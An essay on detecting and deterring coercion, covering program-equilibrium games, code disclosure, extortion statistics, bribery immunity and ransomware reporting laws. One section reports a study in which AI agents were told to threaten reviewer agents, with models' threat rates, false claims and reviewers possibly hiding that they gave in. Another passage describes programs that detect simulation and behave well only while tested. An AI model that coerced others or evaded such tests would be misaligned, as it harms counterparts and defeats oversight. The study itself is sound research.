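Bob's program finds the rule and pays. Alice ends with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000, and neither has sent the other a message. Neither can do better by switching programs while the other's stays the same. If Bob switches to a program that refuses, he loses everything, and if Alice drops her rule, she gets nothing from him. But another pair of programs is equally stable: Bob's refuses to pay no matter what Alice's contains, and Alice's doesn't press the button. The theory doesn't predict which outcome the players will reach.

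The detection argument is strongest when everyone can read Alice's program. The code contains the demand, the harm and the link between them, so an enforcer can repeat Bob's inference line by line. Alice has also made a threat in the ordinary sense, because she published a rule that she knew Bob's program would read. That arguably satisfies even Nozick's condition that the threatener communicate with the target.

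Code can also narrow the gap between what frightens a target and what an enforcer can prove. Suppose Alice's program presses the button with a probability of 11% if Bob refuses. Once Bob reads the code, his credence that refusing will trigger the button is exactly 0.11, just enough to make him pay. The enforcer can read the same line and be sure that the rule exists, even though the harm would probably never happen. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) analyses a similar situation, in which one player can learn the other's probabilities but not the random outcome.

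But the same precision makes threats cheaper. If Bob defies her, Alice loses $500 if her program always presses, but only $55 on average if it presses 11% of the time. The threat is then worth making if the chance that Bob gives in is above about 5%, rather than above one third.

An enforcer could not ban every program that harms another agent unless it gets its way, because that would also ban Tennenholtz's cooperative program, which defects against anyone who won't cooperate. The cooperative agreements in DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper also rest on the threat of punishment. For this reason, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". It gives the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware would work better if the hacker could bind itself to restore the files afterwards, because victims would no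 longer fear paying and losing them anyway. Actors with AI-controlled weapons could attach believable threats to complicated demands. And since some commitments are believable only if no human can step in, a threatener has a reason to hand the decision to a machine. The Soviet Union built such a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated.

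Agents that read each other's code had found no practical application when that report came out in 2025. The early theoretical programs were brittle because they required the other program's text to match exactly. A threat built that way might be triggered just because Bob's programmer had added a blank line. Later designs respond to what the other program would do rather than to its text. Experiments with language models have also begun, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work in which models playing such games both cooperated and deceived.

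Three changes to the example make the enforcer's position worse.

| Case | What the enforcer must inspect | Can it repeat Bob's inference? | Has Alice made a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can read Alice's program | The program | Yes | Yes |
| Only Bob can read it | The program, or whatever Bob kept of it | Only if it gets the code | Yes |
| Alice has no such rule, but Bob predicts the harm from her values | Her aims and means, and how she came to have those aims | Yes, but the result is only a prediction | Usually not |
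| Bob is wrong and Alice would do nothing | Bob's beliefs as well as Alice's program | Only if the evidence misleads them both | No |

### Code that only the target may read

Suppose Alice shows her program only to Bob's program. She has still threatened him, because showing him the rule has the same effect as sending him a threatening letter. An enforcer could repeat Bob's inference from the code as before, but it would now have to get the code from Alice or Bob.

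DiGiovanni and Clifton designed a device that could make this harder, though their purpose was to prevent conflict. In their example, two countries are close to war. The second has a strong army and would like to prove it, since the first would then offer better terms. But inspectors would also learn which of two places is the second country's weak point, and the first could attack it there. So the second country keeps inspectors out, and if the first thinks the second's army is probably weak, they fight. The device is conditional disclosure, in which each side submits a program that reveals its secrets only if the other side's program meets certain conditions, such as a commitment not to exploit them. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with this ability can always reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse.

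Alice could set different conditions, so that her program reveals its rule only to programs that will not pass it on, and not to the enforcer's program.

Alice's refusal to let the enforcer read her code might itself suggest that she is hiding a threat. In the standard theory of disclosure, an agent that can prove something favourable will prove it, so others assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. DiGiovanni and Clifton explain that this reasoning fails when disclosure is costly or exposes something else, as it did for the country with the weak point. Honest agents would have similar reasons to keep an enforcer out of their code, because a counterpart that reads a program may also be able to learn its owner's private information. Alice would then be one of many agents who refuse, most of them innocent. The enforcer could give honest agents less reason to refuse by using conditional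 disclosure itself, with a program bound to report threats and nothing else.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest a way for agents to share code safely. Each agent places a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only their decisions to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

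A threat made inside such a box would be very hard to trace. Bob's copy reads Alice's rule and reports that he should pay $1,000, and Bob pays without learning why. The knowledge condition still holds, but only for the copy. An enforcer that seized all of Bob's records would find an instruction to pay but no reason for it. To repeat the copy's inference, the enforcer would need a copy of its own in the box.

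Commitments are harder to read in neural networks, because they may be implicit in millions of numbers with no line of code that states them. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. This limits Alice as much as the enforcer, because a rule that Bob can't recognise won't frighten him. If he does recognise it, some method of reading her network must exist, and the enforcer needs that method as well as Bob's access to the network.

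### Harm predicted from the threatener's values

Now suppose there is no rule. Bob's shop draws customers from Alice's whenever he opens on a Sunday, and if he kept doing so, she would gain $800 by ruining him. Pressing the button costs her $500, so her net gain would be $300. Her program doesn't mention Bob, but it searches for profit and would eventually find this opportunity. Bob works this out and closes on Sundays.

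To follow Bob's reasoning, an enforcer would have to know what Alice wants, what she can do and how much business his Sundays cost her. With those facts and equal skill, it could reach the same conclusion, but it would have only a prediction about Alice, with no evidence that she had done anything. The best record of the inference might be Bob's own reasoning, but there may be no such record if he is an AI agent that doesn't write its reasoning out.

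It is hard to call this a threat, because Alice did not create the prospect of harm to make Bob comply. She may not even have noticed that he closes on Sundays. He avoids her as a walker avoids a field with a bull in it. Bachrach and Baratz make a related point against the earlier writers Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan, for whom having power meant being taken into account in what others do. They object that, taken strictly, this definition gives power to a farmer who sells a thousandth of one per cent of the wheat. Similarly, if every anticipated harm were a threat, nearly everyone would be making threats.

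The case changes if Alice acquired her motive on purpose. Suppose she used to care only about money, and ruining Bob would have gained her nothing. She then rewrites her program to place a value of $800 on ruining anyone who opens on a Sunday, because she knows that Bob will study her values and conclude that she would ruin him for opening. Her program still contains no demand, but she has made a threat, because she created the prospect of harm in order to change what he does. An enforcer that examined only her present values could not tell the two cases apart. It would need her history, perhaps from old copies of her program or records of her training, to judge whether she would have adopted those values if nobody had been able to predict her behaviour.

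With AI agents, there may be no such decision to find. A developer might train many agents and keep the ones that earn most. If rivals give way to agents with vindictive values, those agents will earn more, so the developer will keep more of them. The vindictiveness then spreads because it extracts concessions, although neither the developer nor the agents chose it for that purpose. Under the definition used here, this is not a threat, since nobody created the prospect of retaliation to make anyone comply. A ban that did not cover this case would still allow the same harm to arise through selection, and the enforcer would have to look for it in how developers choose their agents.

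### When the target is wrong

Bob may also be wrong about the threat. Suppose he has heard that Alice has a temper, sees a button on her desk and sends her $1,000. The button is a doorbell, and she assumes he is repaying an old loan. Bachrach and Baratz call this the "rule of misanticipated reactions" in a footnote. Someone grudgingly does what he thinks another person wants, and later learns that he misread the other's wishes or that no punishment was coming.

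Bob lost $1,000 because he believed he was being threatened, but nobody had made a threat. Alice wasn't even bluffing, since she never tried to get anything from him.

The detection argument works poorly here. If Bob reasoned well from misleading evidence, an enforcer with the same evidence and equal ability would make the same mistake and accuse an innocent person, even though step 3 of the argument would be true. If Bob reasoned badly, a competent enforcer would not reach his conclusion, and it would not know why he paid unless it knew what he believed. Either way, the enforcer needs access to Alice's program, which Bob lacks.

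Such mistakes would be common even among careful targets. Suppose 100 people in Bob's position each have an accurate credence of 0.2 that they are in danger. They all pay, because 0.2 is above the threshold of 0.1, but only about 20 of them are in danger, so about 80 pay needlessly. When somebody has stated a demand, the enforcer at least knows that somebody wanted the money.

Alice could also learn what Bob mistakenly thinks the doorbell is and move it to the window so that he can see it. She would then be bluffing without saying anything. The doorbell and Bob's fear would be the same as before, but Alice would now know about his mistake and be exploiting it. Neither Bob nor an enforcer with only his information would know that.

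### Who gains when one agent can simulate another

Bob would not have paid if he had been able to check. With a credence of 0.2 that Alice would harm him if he didn't pay, his best choice without checking is to pay and keep $9,000. If he could learn what Alice would do, he would keep all $10,000 in the four cases out of five where she is harmless and pay in the fifth, for an average of $9,800, so the information is worth $800 to him.

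In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to run the other's program in advance to see what it will do. This can build trust. In their main example, a saver with $100,000 considers letting a company's AI manage her money. If the AI is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and the company share equally. If it isn't, the company takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, she expects theft and walks away. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly, and the company cheats 7% of the time. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

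In the button case, being able to simulate the other player can hurt the player who has that ability. Suppose Alice chooses in advance whether to bind herself to press after a refusal, and Bob can simulate her before he decides. If simulating costs him anything, peace is stable, because Alice has no reason to bind herself when Bob isn't looking, and he has no reason to look when she hasn't bound herself. If somebody pays Bob to simulate her, he always does, and he responds sensibly to what he finds. Alice then earns $1,000 by binding herself, so the peaceful outcome disappears. This follows from the paper's general result that when simulation is subsidised, the simulated player in effect moves first and the simulator can only react. In one of the paper's games, this lowers the simulator's payoff from 2 to 1, even though nobody forces it to simulate.

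If Alice can read Bob's program and he can't read hers, he moves first. He submits a program that never pays, she sees that a threat would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, and she leaves him alone. Bob is therefore safest when others can read his program but he can't read theirs. These results assume that a player who reads the other's program then makes the best response to it, which Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge limits their findings. If Bob could read Alice's program and still bind himself never to pay, reading it would do him no harm.

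So Alice may want to help Bob read her program, or even pay him to read it. An honest company might do the same, and *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* mentions that a player who wants trust may make its robot easier to understand or subsidise the cost of simulating it. An enforcer therefore can't treat openness towards customers as a sign of innocence.

Other agents might object to giving the enforcer the power to simulate Alice for itself. Kovařík and colleagues describe two partners who start a successful business and protect the profits with a four-letter password that only one of them chooses and knows. If the other could simulate that choice, he would learn the password and take the money, so the first would never agree to start the business. An enforcer able to simulate everyone could learn everyone's passwords in the same way.

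Alice could also cheat by handing over fake code, changing her program after sharing it, or writing a program that detects when it is being simulated and behaves well until the test is over. DiGiovanni and Clifton guard against a similar trick by hiding from each program how deep in a chain of simulations it is running. Otherwise, a program could cooperate in the simulations and defect in the real game.

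Alice has the opposite incentive with Bob. She wants his simulation of her to be accurate, because he will pay only if it shows that she would press the button. The enforcer's best test may therefore be to run her program against a copy of Bob's, so that her program can't distinguish the enforcer from a target. Bob would have to give the enforcer his program for this test.

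## Why would a target hide that it is being coerced?

An enforcer that wants to run Alice's program against a copy of Bob's has to ask Bob for the copy, and Bob may have good reasons not to tell the enforcer about Alice. If he read her letter, believed it and paid because of it, the knowledge condition is fully met, but the enforcer learns nothing from him if he stays silent.

### When paying is better than reporting

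Suppose Bob can either pay Alice or refuse and tell the enforcer, which then has a chance *g* of protecting him completely. As before, *h* is the harm, *c* is the cost of complying, and *p* is his credence that Alice will do the harm if nobody stops her. Refusing and reporting costs him (1 − *g*)*ph* on average and paying costs him *c*, so he reports only if

*g* > 1 − *c*/(*ph*).

The more strongly targets believe a threat, the better the enforcer must be at protecting them before they will talk to it. If Bob's credence that Alice would press the button is 0.2, the enforcer has to protect more than half of the people who come to it. If he is certain that she would, it has to protect more than 90%. Even an enforcer with a success rate of 80% would hear nothing from any target whose credence was above 0.5.

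Alice can make Bob less willing to report her by demanding silence. Kidnappers often tell a family not to call the police, and Alice can commit to pressing the button if she learns that Bob has talked. If this raises his credence that she would press it from 0.2 to 1, the enforcer's success rate must be 90%, rather than 50%, before he is willing to report her. Bob faces a similar problem if he pays first and considers reporting her afterwards. If a report would get his $1,000 back when the enforcer succeeded but cost him his remaining $9,000 when it failed, he would again want a success rate above 90%. Alice loses almost nothing by demanding silence as long as Bob obeys, but the demand will frighten him only if he thinks she would find out that he had talked.

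### Secrets, reputations and offences

The formula assumes that reporting does no harm in itself, which is false when the threat is to reveal a secret. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 not to tell Bob's wife that Bob has gambled away their savings, and Bob would pay up to $10,000 to stop her finding out. To report the threat, Bob has to tell the secret to a police officer and perhaps later to a court. If he thinks there is a 15% chance that his wife will hear about it that way, reporting costs him $1,500 on average. That is more than the blackmailer wants, so Bob will pay even if the police catch every blackmailer.

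A shopkeeper who has paid one gang may not want a second gang to hear about it. Baumann points out that giving in encourages other threateners, but this happens only if they find out, so secrecy protects the target as well as the gang. If Bob expects that news of his payment would bring $2,000 of new demands, he won't report Alice publicly even if he is sure to get his $1,000 back. A shopkeeper who refused to pay, however, gains from being known as someone who refuses. An enforcer that waits for targets to come forward will therefore tend to hear from those who were threatened but not coerced.

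A target may hide coercion because complying was itself an offence. Suppose a gang threatens to hurt a bank clerk's family unless he hands over customers' account details. Once he has done so, he can't report the gang without confessing to a crime. The law may excuse him because he acted under duress, but he can't count on that, and he could lose his job either way. The gang can now also threaten to tell the bank what he did. A company that pays hackers to unlock its files may have a similar problem if government sanctions make it illegal to pay them.

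The gambler, the shopkeeper and the clerk could each tell the enforcer everything it needs in a few minutes, but they have decided not to. The enforcer depends on their help unless it can search their records, which might be enough.

### Saving face

Some targets keep quiet because they would be ashamed of giving in. Political scientists have studied this in threats between governments, where both sides can benefit from secrecy.

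A leader may hide that he is being threatened because giving in publicly would hurt him at home. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) analyses a model of this situation. In the model, if the threat is private, the leader can give in to avoid the risk of an unwarranted war without his voters learning that anyone threatened him. The usual theory focuses on the leader making the threat, who faces audience costs, the political damage at home from threatening another country publicly and then backing down. These costs make a public threat believable, and a private threat doesn't create them, so the theory predicts that it should achieve little. Kurizaki finds that a private threat can be as compelling as a fully credible public one, even though its own credibility is limited.

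Bob's decision illustrates part of the logic, though Kurizaki's model is a game between two leaders. Suppose Bob would give $4,000 to avoid looking weak. If Alice threatens him publicly, complying costs him $5,000 in all, so he pays only if his credence is above 0.5. If she threatens him privately, complying costs him $1,000, so he pays if his credence is above 0.1. A private threat would therefore work at a credence of 0.2, while a public one would fail even at 0.4.

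Kurizaki's historical example is the Alaska Boundary Dispute, a quarrel over the border between Alaska and Canada that a tribunal settled in 1903, mostly in favour of the United States. Britain handled Canada's foreign affairs at the time, and President Theodore Roosevelt had let the British government know, largely through private letters and conversations, that he was willing to use force.

Alice also gains from keeping the threat private. Bob is more likely to give in, and if he refuses, she can drop the threat without anyone seeing her back down. Bob may prefer not to be threatened at all, but if he is, he would rather it happen privately. So neither of them wants an enforcer to hear about the threat.

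Kurizaki accepts that private threats are less credible than public ones. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* questions the idea that private words are easy to dismiss. It argues that policymakers struggle to pick out real signals from noise, and that private messages are more precise and direct than public statements. It examines this by applying machine learning to more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. If private messages have this advantage, governments have a reason to threaten each other privately even when nobody's pride is at stake.

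### When reporting is not worth the trouble

A target may also keep quiet because dealing with the enforcer would be a greater burden than meeting the threatener's demand. Evidence from Mexico suggests that such reasons are common among victims of crime in general. *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública (ENVIPE)* (2025), an annual survey by the national statistics agency, INEGI, covered a random sample of 102,076 homes. In March and April 2025, interviewers asked people about crimes against them in 2024, including those they never reported. Victims had reported only 9.6% of the crimes. Their most common reasons for not reporting were that it would be a waste of time (34.6%) and that they distrusted the authorities (14.0%).

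The 2026 survey produced similar figures for crimes in 2025, 35.8% and 13%, according to Crónica's *El 74% de los mexicanos se sienten inseguros* (2026). Other victims mentioned long procedures, hostile officials and a fear of extortion. INEGI also surveys businesses, and La Razón's *Sin denuncia o una indagatoria, 92% de delitos contra la IP* (2026) lists fear of extortion among the reasons for not reporting crimes that relate to how institutions perform. This suggests that some owners expected officials to extort them if they reported a crime.

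Reporting often achieves little. According to ABC Color's *Solo uno de cada 100 delitos en México tuvo una resolución positiva* (2026), victims reported about 3 million crimes in 2025, the authorities investigated about 2.2 million of them, and 16% of the investigations ended well for the victim. A report therefore had roughly a 12% chance of a good result. If a good result means that Bob gets his money back, and reporting costs him a day's work worth $100, then reporting is worthwhile only if Alice took more than about $830. Small demands are the least worth reporting, and a target may also meet them on very little evidence.

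### How much extortion goes unreported

For each type of crime, INEGI calculates a "hidden figure", the share of crimes that victims did not report or reported without prosecutors opening a case file. The 2026 survey of 102,032 homes took place between February and April. *Una fotografía de la inseguridad en México* (Zuckermann, 2026), by the columnist Leo Zuckermann, gives its results by type of crime.

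| Type of crime | Hidden figure for 2024 | Hidden figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Extortion | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Car theft | 35.7% | 33.8% |
| All crimes in the survey | 93.2% | 93.4% |

So prosecutors opened a file for only about 2.5% of extortions in 2025. They open one for about three in four reports in general. If the rate is the same for extortion reports, victims reported between 3% and 4% of extortions.

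People who distrust the authorities still report stolen cars, so bad policing can't fully explain why targets hide coercion. Car owners probably need a police report to claim on their insurance, they have no secret to protect, and they usually have no reason to fear that the thief will punish them for talking.

Even 2.5% may be too high. Extortion made up 19.8% of the 33.8 million crimes in the survey, or about 6.7 million cases, and 2.5% of those would be roughly 167,000 case files. The government counted far fewer extortion victims, 6,562 in the first half of 2026, according to Riviera Maya News' *Extortion in Mexico Hits Highest Level in 11 Years, Coparmex Says* (2026). The two sources count different things, but INEGI itself warns that people may confuse a case file with a simpler written record of what happened.

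Much of this extortion probably coerced nobody, so these figures don't mean that 97% of coerced people hid the fact. La Razón's *Extorsión, desafío principal; 97% de cifra negra* (2026) reports that two government hotlines had received about 261,000 calls about extortion by 30 June 2026, and that 88.4% of them concerned attempts that had not succeeded. Businesses suffered an estimated 787,000 extortions in 2025, nine in ten of them by phone. Someone who hangs up on a threatening stranger has little reason to go to the prosecutor's office to report it. But people who paid may be less willing to call a hotline, so the 88.4% may overstate how often extortion fails.

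The published reasons for silence also cover all crimes together, so they don't show how many victims of extortion were frightened, ashamed or just busy. In the business survey, 93% of all crimes against the smallest businesses stayed hidden, compared with about 70% for large companies. This may be partly because filling in forms is a bigger burden for a shop with two employees than for a firm with a legal department, though large firms may also suffer different crimes.

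### AI agents that approve after a threat

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) believe *Inter-Agent Influence* is the first study aimed specifically at coercion between AI agents. In its main tests, one agent submits a request and another approves or rejects it. The request may be a plan for using personal data, a piece of code or a draft research report, and each contains a flaw that justifies rejection. The agents take turns for up to eight messages, and the reviewer must decide by the end.

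In the coercion runs, the experimenters told the first agent to use coercion and gave it tools that could serve as leverage, but left it to discover this itself. In the research report scenario, for example, it could file reports against the reviewer for causing delays, and enough reports would trigger a formal review of the reviewer's role. It could also flag the lead author, a named young scientist whose tenure depended on the publication. The reviewer received an alert for each report filed against it, so it could see that the threats were real. Six language models played the first agent and three played the reviewer, with 100 coercion runs for each combination of models and scenario.

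The table shows how many percentage points coercion added to the approval rate, compared with runs in which nobody told the first agent to influence the reviewer.

| Request | Runs in which the agent attempted coercion and followed its other instructions | All coercion runs |
|---|---|---|
| Use of personal data | No effect | No effect |
| Computer code | About 30 | 13.9 |
| Research report | About 30 | 8.6 |
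| All three combined | 15.0 | 5.7 |

The effects over all runs are smaller largely because one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to coerce in 95% of its runs. Over all runs, telling the agent to deceive the reviewer raised approval by 31 points, and telling it to persuade the reviewer raised it by 19. Both columns may also overstate the effect of coercion, because a reviewer under pressure had several chances to change its mind, whereas the comparison runs ended with the reviewer's first decision. A different statistical method, which avoids comparing runs selected in different ways, gave an estimate of 9.5 points for the effect of a coercion attempt, or about 6 after a further correction.

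Reviewers approved 943 requests after a threat. Their approval messages included 71 sentences that mentioned the threats or their costs, so at most 71 of the approvals (about 8%) mentioned them. None of those sentences gave a threat or its cost as a reason to approve. When reviewers instead rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and 77% of the time they said it had no bearing on their assessment.

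Smith and colleagues offer two readings of the approvals. One is that argument alone persuaded the reviewers. Nearly all the approvals (99.7%) came either in the reviewer's first reply or after the other agent had also argued its case, and 42% of the coercion runs contained a false claim, which may have helped. Models that threatened more often also didn't win more approvals. In the coercion runs, Claude Opus 4.6 almost never threatened a reviewer and won approval 18% of the time. Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98% of its runs and also got 18%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in all of theirs and got 13% and 12%. On this reading, the reviewers resemble the robbery victim who pays out of pity, because they knew about the threat but it did not coerce them, so they had no coercion to hide.

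The other reading is that the reviewers gave in to the threat and pointed to the arguments to save face, as people and governments do. The code reviewer would have had another reason to leave the threat out. Its written policy did not allow it to consider urgency, business pressure or organisational consequences when judging how serious a flaw was. By citing the threat in its approval, it would have admitted breaching that policy, just as the bank clerk's report would have been a confession.

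Another test limited the use of argument. Two AI assistants negotiated a meeting time for their employers. The coercing assistant was not allowed to argue the merits or accept a different time, but it could post a damaging review of the other assistant's employer or report the other assistant for misconduct. It got the time it wanted in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% in ordinary negotiations, and 44.7% of runs ended with no meeting. The threats still may not explain the concessions, because an assistant may accept a bad time just to get a meeting arranged if its counterpart won't compromise.

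The experiment does not show that the reviewers concealed coercion. The threats almost always came with arguments, and the approval messages would look the same whether the reviewers were hiding coercion or had been persuaded. To separate the two, an experimenter could give reviewers identical arguments with and without a threat, then have a third party ask those that approved why they did. If the threat raised the approval rate but the reviewers still cited only the arguments, they would be leaving out part of the reason. They might be hiding the threat's influence or, like the young man who obeys his rich uncle, they might be unaware of it.

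An enforcer with the transcripts of these runs would not have needed the reviewers to admit they were threatened, because most of the models that coerced made their threats openly. An enforcer with only the reviewers' decisions and stated reasons would have learned of most of the threats that ended in rejection, but at most 8% of those that ended in approval.

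## What can an enforcer do when the target will not report?

An enforcer could investigate everyone reported for making a threat and no one else. But if investigators visit Alice only after Bob reports her, a visit proves that he did. She can commit to pressing the button whenever investigators come, and if this keeps Bob from reporting her, she never has to follow through.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model this problem as a game between an enforcer, a wrongdoer and a potential whistleblower. The wrongdoer can credibly threaten to retaliate if the enforcer intervenes. The more closely the enforcer's actions follow the reports, the more efficiently the wrongdoer can use that threat to discourage reporting. The enforcer therefore has to make its actions depend less on reports, for instance by sometimes acting without a report and sometimes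 ignoring one.

Some invented figures show why this can work. Suppose a visit costs Alice $400 on average, because some visits end in a fine. Pressing the button costs her another $500, and a visit does not stop her from pressing it. Bob reports her unless she demands his silence.

| Chance of a visit after a report | Chance of a visit without one | Alice's average cost if she demands silence | Her average cost if she lets Bob talk |
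|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $0 | $400 |
| 100% | 20% | $180 | $400 |
| 60% | 40% | $360 | $240 |

In the second row, Alice gets a visit one time in five even though Bob has obeyed her, and she then has to press the button. She therefore gains less from demanding silence, but it is still worth demanding. In the third row, she does better to let him talk.

The drawback is that the enforcer visits 40% of the people nobody has complained about and ignores 40% of the complaints. The method also depends on retaliation being costly. If pressing the button cost Alice only $50, demanding silence would cost her $180 in the third row, and she would go back to demanding it.

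### Recording some complaints at random

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested a related idea at two clothing factories in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned workers outside working hours and asked what their line supervisors had done to them in the past year. One question covered threatening behaviour, such as a supervisor telling a worker he would harm them unless they met his demands. Two others covered physical and sexual harassment.

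The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers and randomly assigned them to different versions of the survey. For about half, the system recorded their answers as given. For the rest, it kept every "yes" but changed about one "no" in five to "yes", and the interviewer explained this beforehand. A supervisor who got hold of these records couldn't be sure that any particular worker had complained.

| Supervisor's behaviour | Complaints in the ordinary survey | Increase from random recording | Estimated rate with random recording | Chance that a recorded "yes" was a real complaint |
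|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 13.5% | 44% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 5.7% | 23% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 7.7% | 29% |

The last column is calculated from the estimated rates. If 13.5% of workers complain of threats and the system changes a fifth of the other answers to "yes", it records "yes" for 30.8% of workers, and 44% of those workers actually complained. Researchers can reverse this calculation to estimate the true number of complaints without knowing who made them.

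Other versions of the survey added friendly conversation or left out questions about the worker's team, but neither change had a clear effect on its own. Interviewers also directly asked all workers a sensitive question about supervisors obstructing requests for leave. Both groups answered it the same way, which suggests that the random recording had not just made workers more trusting in general. But the script also included an assurance that reporting was safe, and the researchers accept that they can't fully separate its effect from that of the random recording.

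Having a machine change the answers avoids a problem with an older method, in which respondents privately roll a die and say "yes" on certain numbers whatever the truth is. People who fear retaliation may ignore the die and say "no". If everyone does this, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. With machine recording, some complaints appear even if every worker says "no".

The complaints were also widely scattered. In the versions that recorded teams, with about seven workers surveyed per team, an estimated 72% of teams had at least one worker who reported threats. Only 17% of those teams had a second such worker. An enforcer that waited for two people to accuse the same supervisor would miss most cases.

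A recorded complaint that is 44% likely to be real is far too weak to justify dismissing anyone. Boudreau and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as training the supervisor, reviewing his work more closely or moving the worker to another team. An enforcer could also use recorded complaints to decide whom to investigate, then decide whom to punish based on what the investigation finds.

Nobody has tested that part. The factory's managers received only overall totals, so no supervisor suffered because of a complaint, and none had much reason to retaliate. Workers also had little to gain by lying, though they might if complaints affected promotions. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's theory suggests starting with very light enforcement and making reports less revealing until people are willing to complain. The enforcer can then increase enforcement without changing how much the reports reveal.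 The factory experiment completed only the first step.

### Immunity for people who pay

Random recording protects people from retaliation. It does nothing for a target who fears prosecution because paying was itself a crime.

Basu (2011), in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe*, proposed a remedy for this while he was chief economic adviser to the Indian government. His proposal covered "harassment bribes", which people pay to get something they are entitled to. For example, a tax officer may hold back a refund until the taxpayer gives him cash. If we compare the taxpayer's position with what she has a right to, the officer is threatening her.

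Under India's 1988 law, a taxpayer who paid a bribe and the officer who took it both faced between six months and five years in prison. Once she had paid, both therefore wanted to keep it secret. Basu proposed making it legal to give such a bribe, doubling the fine for taking one, and returning the money to the payer. She would then gain from exposing the officer, and might photograph the handover or write down the numbers on the banknotes. An officer who expected this would not ask for the bribe.

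Basu noted that this would work less well for people who pay regularly. An agent who deals with the same officials every week needs their trust and may value it more than a refund. Officials would also risk blackmail and false accusations, which Basu would discourage with heavier penalties.

Another difficulty, which the economist Jean Drèze pointed out in *The bribing game* (2011), is that Basu did not explain how a court would tell harassment bribes from other bribes. A builder who paid for a contract he didn't deserve would have good reason to say that the official had forced him. The court would then have to decide what he was entitled to, which is the baseline problem again. *Legalizing Bribes*, by Spagnolo and Dufwenberg, modifies the scheme to give immunity only to people who report the bribe, so a payer who stayed silent could still be punished.

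In *Letting the Briber Go Free*, Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013) tested Basu's idea on 360 students in Hyderabad, India. Half played officials and half played citizens, for real money. An official could provide a service honestly, leaving both players with 500 rupees, or demand a bribe of up to 200. A citizen who refused to pay got 50 rupees. A citizen who paid could then choose to report the bribe, which raised the chance that the authorities would discover it from 5% to 40%.

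Suppose the official demanded 150 rupees. With both sides liable, the citizen ended up with 295 rupees on average by paying quietly and 260 by reporting. With immunity and a refund, she got 307.50 by paying quietly and 360 by reporting. Across all possible demands, the change raised the share of citizens who paid and reported from 25% to 59% and cut the share who paid quietly from 58% to 19%. The share of officials who demanded bribes fell from 38% to 24%, but this difference was only marginally significant.

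In another version, an official who escaped punishment after a report could spend 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen. Retaliating earned him nothing, but 44% of officials chose to do it. At that rate, reporting a demand for 150 rupees still gained the citizen about 13 rupees on average, but reporting a demand for 100 lost her about 5. Reporting fell when officials could retaliate. When citizens also lost the refund, it fell to a level statistically indistinguishable from that with both sides liable.

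Immunity therefore seems to work best when the official loses his power over the citizen after a report. People also have to expect the authorities to apply the law. Radoniqi and Dasgupta (2021, *Republic of Beliefs*) manipulated participants' beliefs about the legal environment in a later experiment and found that introducing an anti-corruption law was not enough by itself.

### Compulsory reports and banned payments

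An enforcer can also require targets to report threats. If nearly all targets comply, reporting no longer singles anyone out as defiant, and a target can tell the threatener that it had no choice.

Governments have begun to require ransomware victims to report the ransoms they pay. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 requires businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report a ransom payment within 72 hours, and limits how officials can use the report against the business. In the United States, a 2022 law sets a 24-hour limit for operators of critical infrastructure and leaves the details to regulations from the federal cybersecurity agency.

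Under broader plans that Britain announced on 3 December 2026, medium and large companies will have to report attacks within 72 hours of discovering them and tell the authorities if they pay a ransom, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. Reporting is currently mostly voluntary. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* puts the number of voluntary reports from businesses in the past year at just over 300.

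Britain will also ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* adds that the rules should also cover threats to publish stolen data, and that organisations that break the ban could face fines.

This is nearly the opposite of Basu's proposal, because it punishes the party under threat. The difference makes some sense. An Indian taxpayer can usually identify the officer who demanded the bribe, so her report may get him punished. But a hospital often can't identify its attackers, and the British government believes most of the groups are based in Russia, where British police can't arrest them. Even if reports rarely lead to punishment, the government can still try to make the attacks unprofitable.

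A ban also gives the target something like a conditional commitment never to pay. If attackers believe that British hospitals will refuse, they have less reason to attack one. But a hospital may still be tempted to pay secretly. Suppose it expects to lose £8 million if it refuses, the ransom is £1 million, and it thinks a payment has a 50% chance of leading to a £5 million fine. Paying secretly would cost it £3.5 million on average. If it paid, it would have an offence to hide, like the bank clerk.

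According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*, the UK government has not said when its ban on ransomware payments will start or how it will enforce it. The government also did not mention an earlier proposal to make businesses not covered by the ban notify it before paying. That proposal would have given an enforcer a chance to step in before the money moved, whereas a report made after payment mainly helps it investigate.

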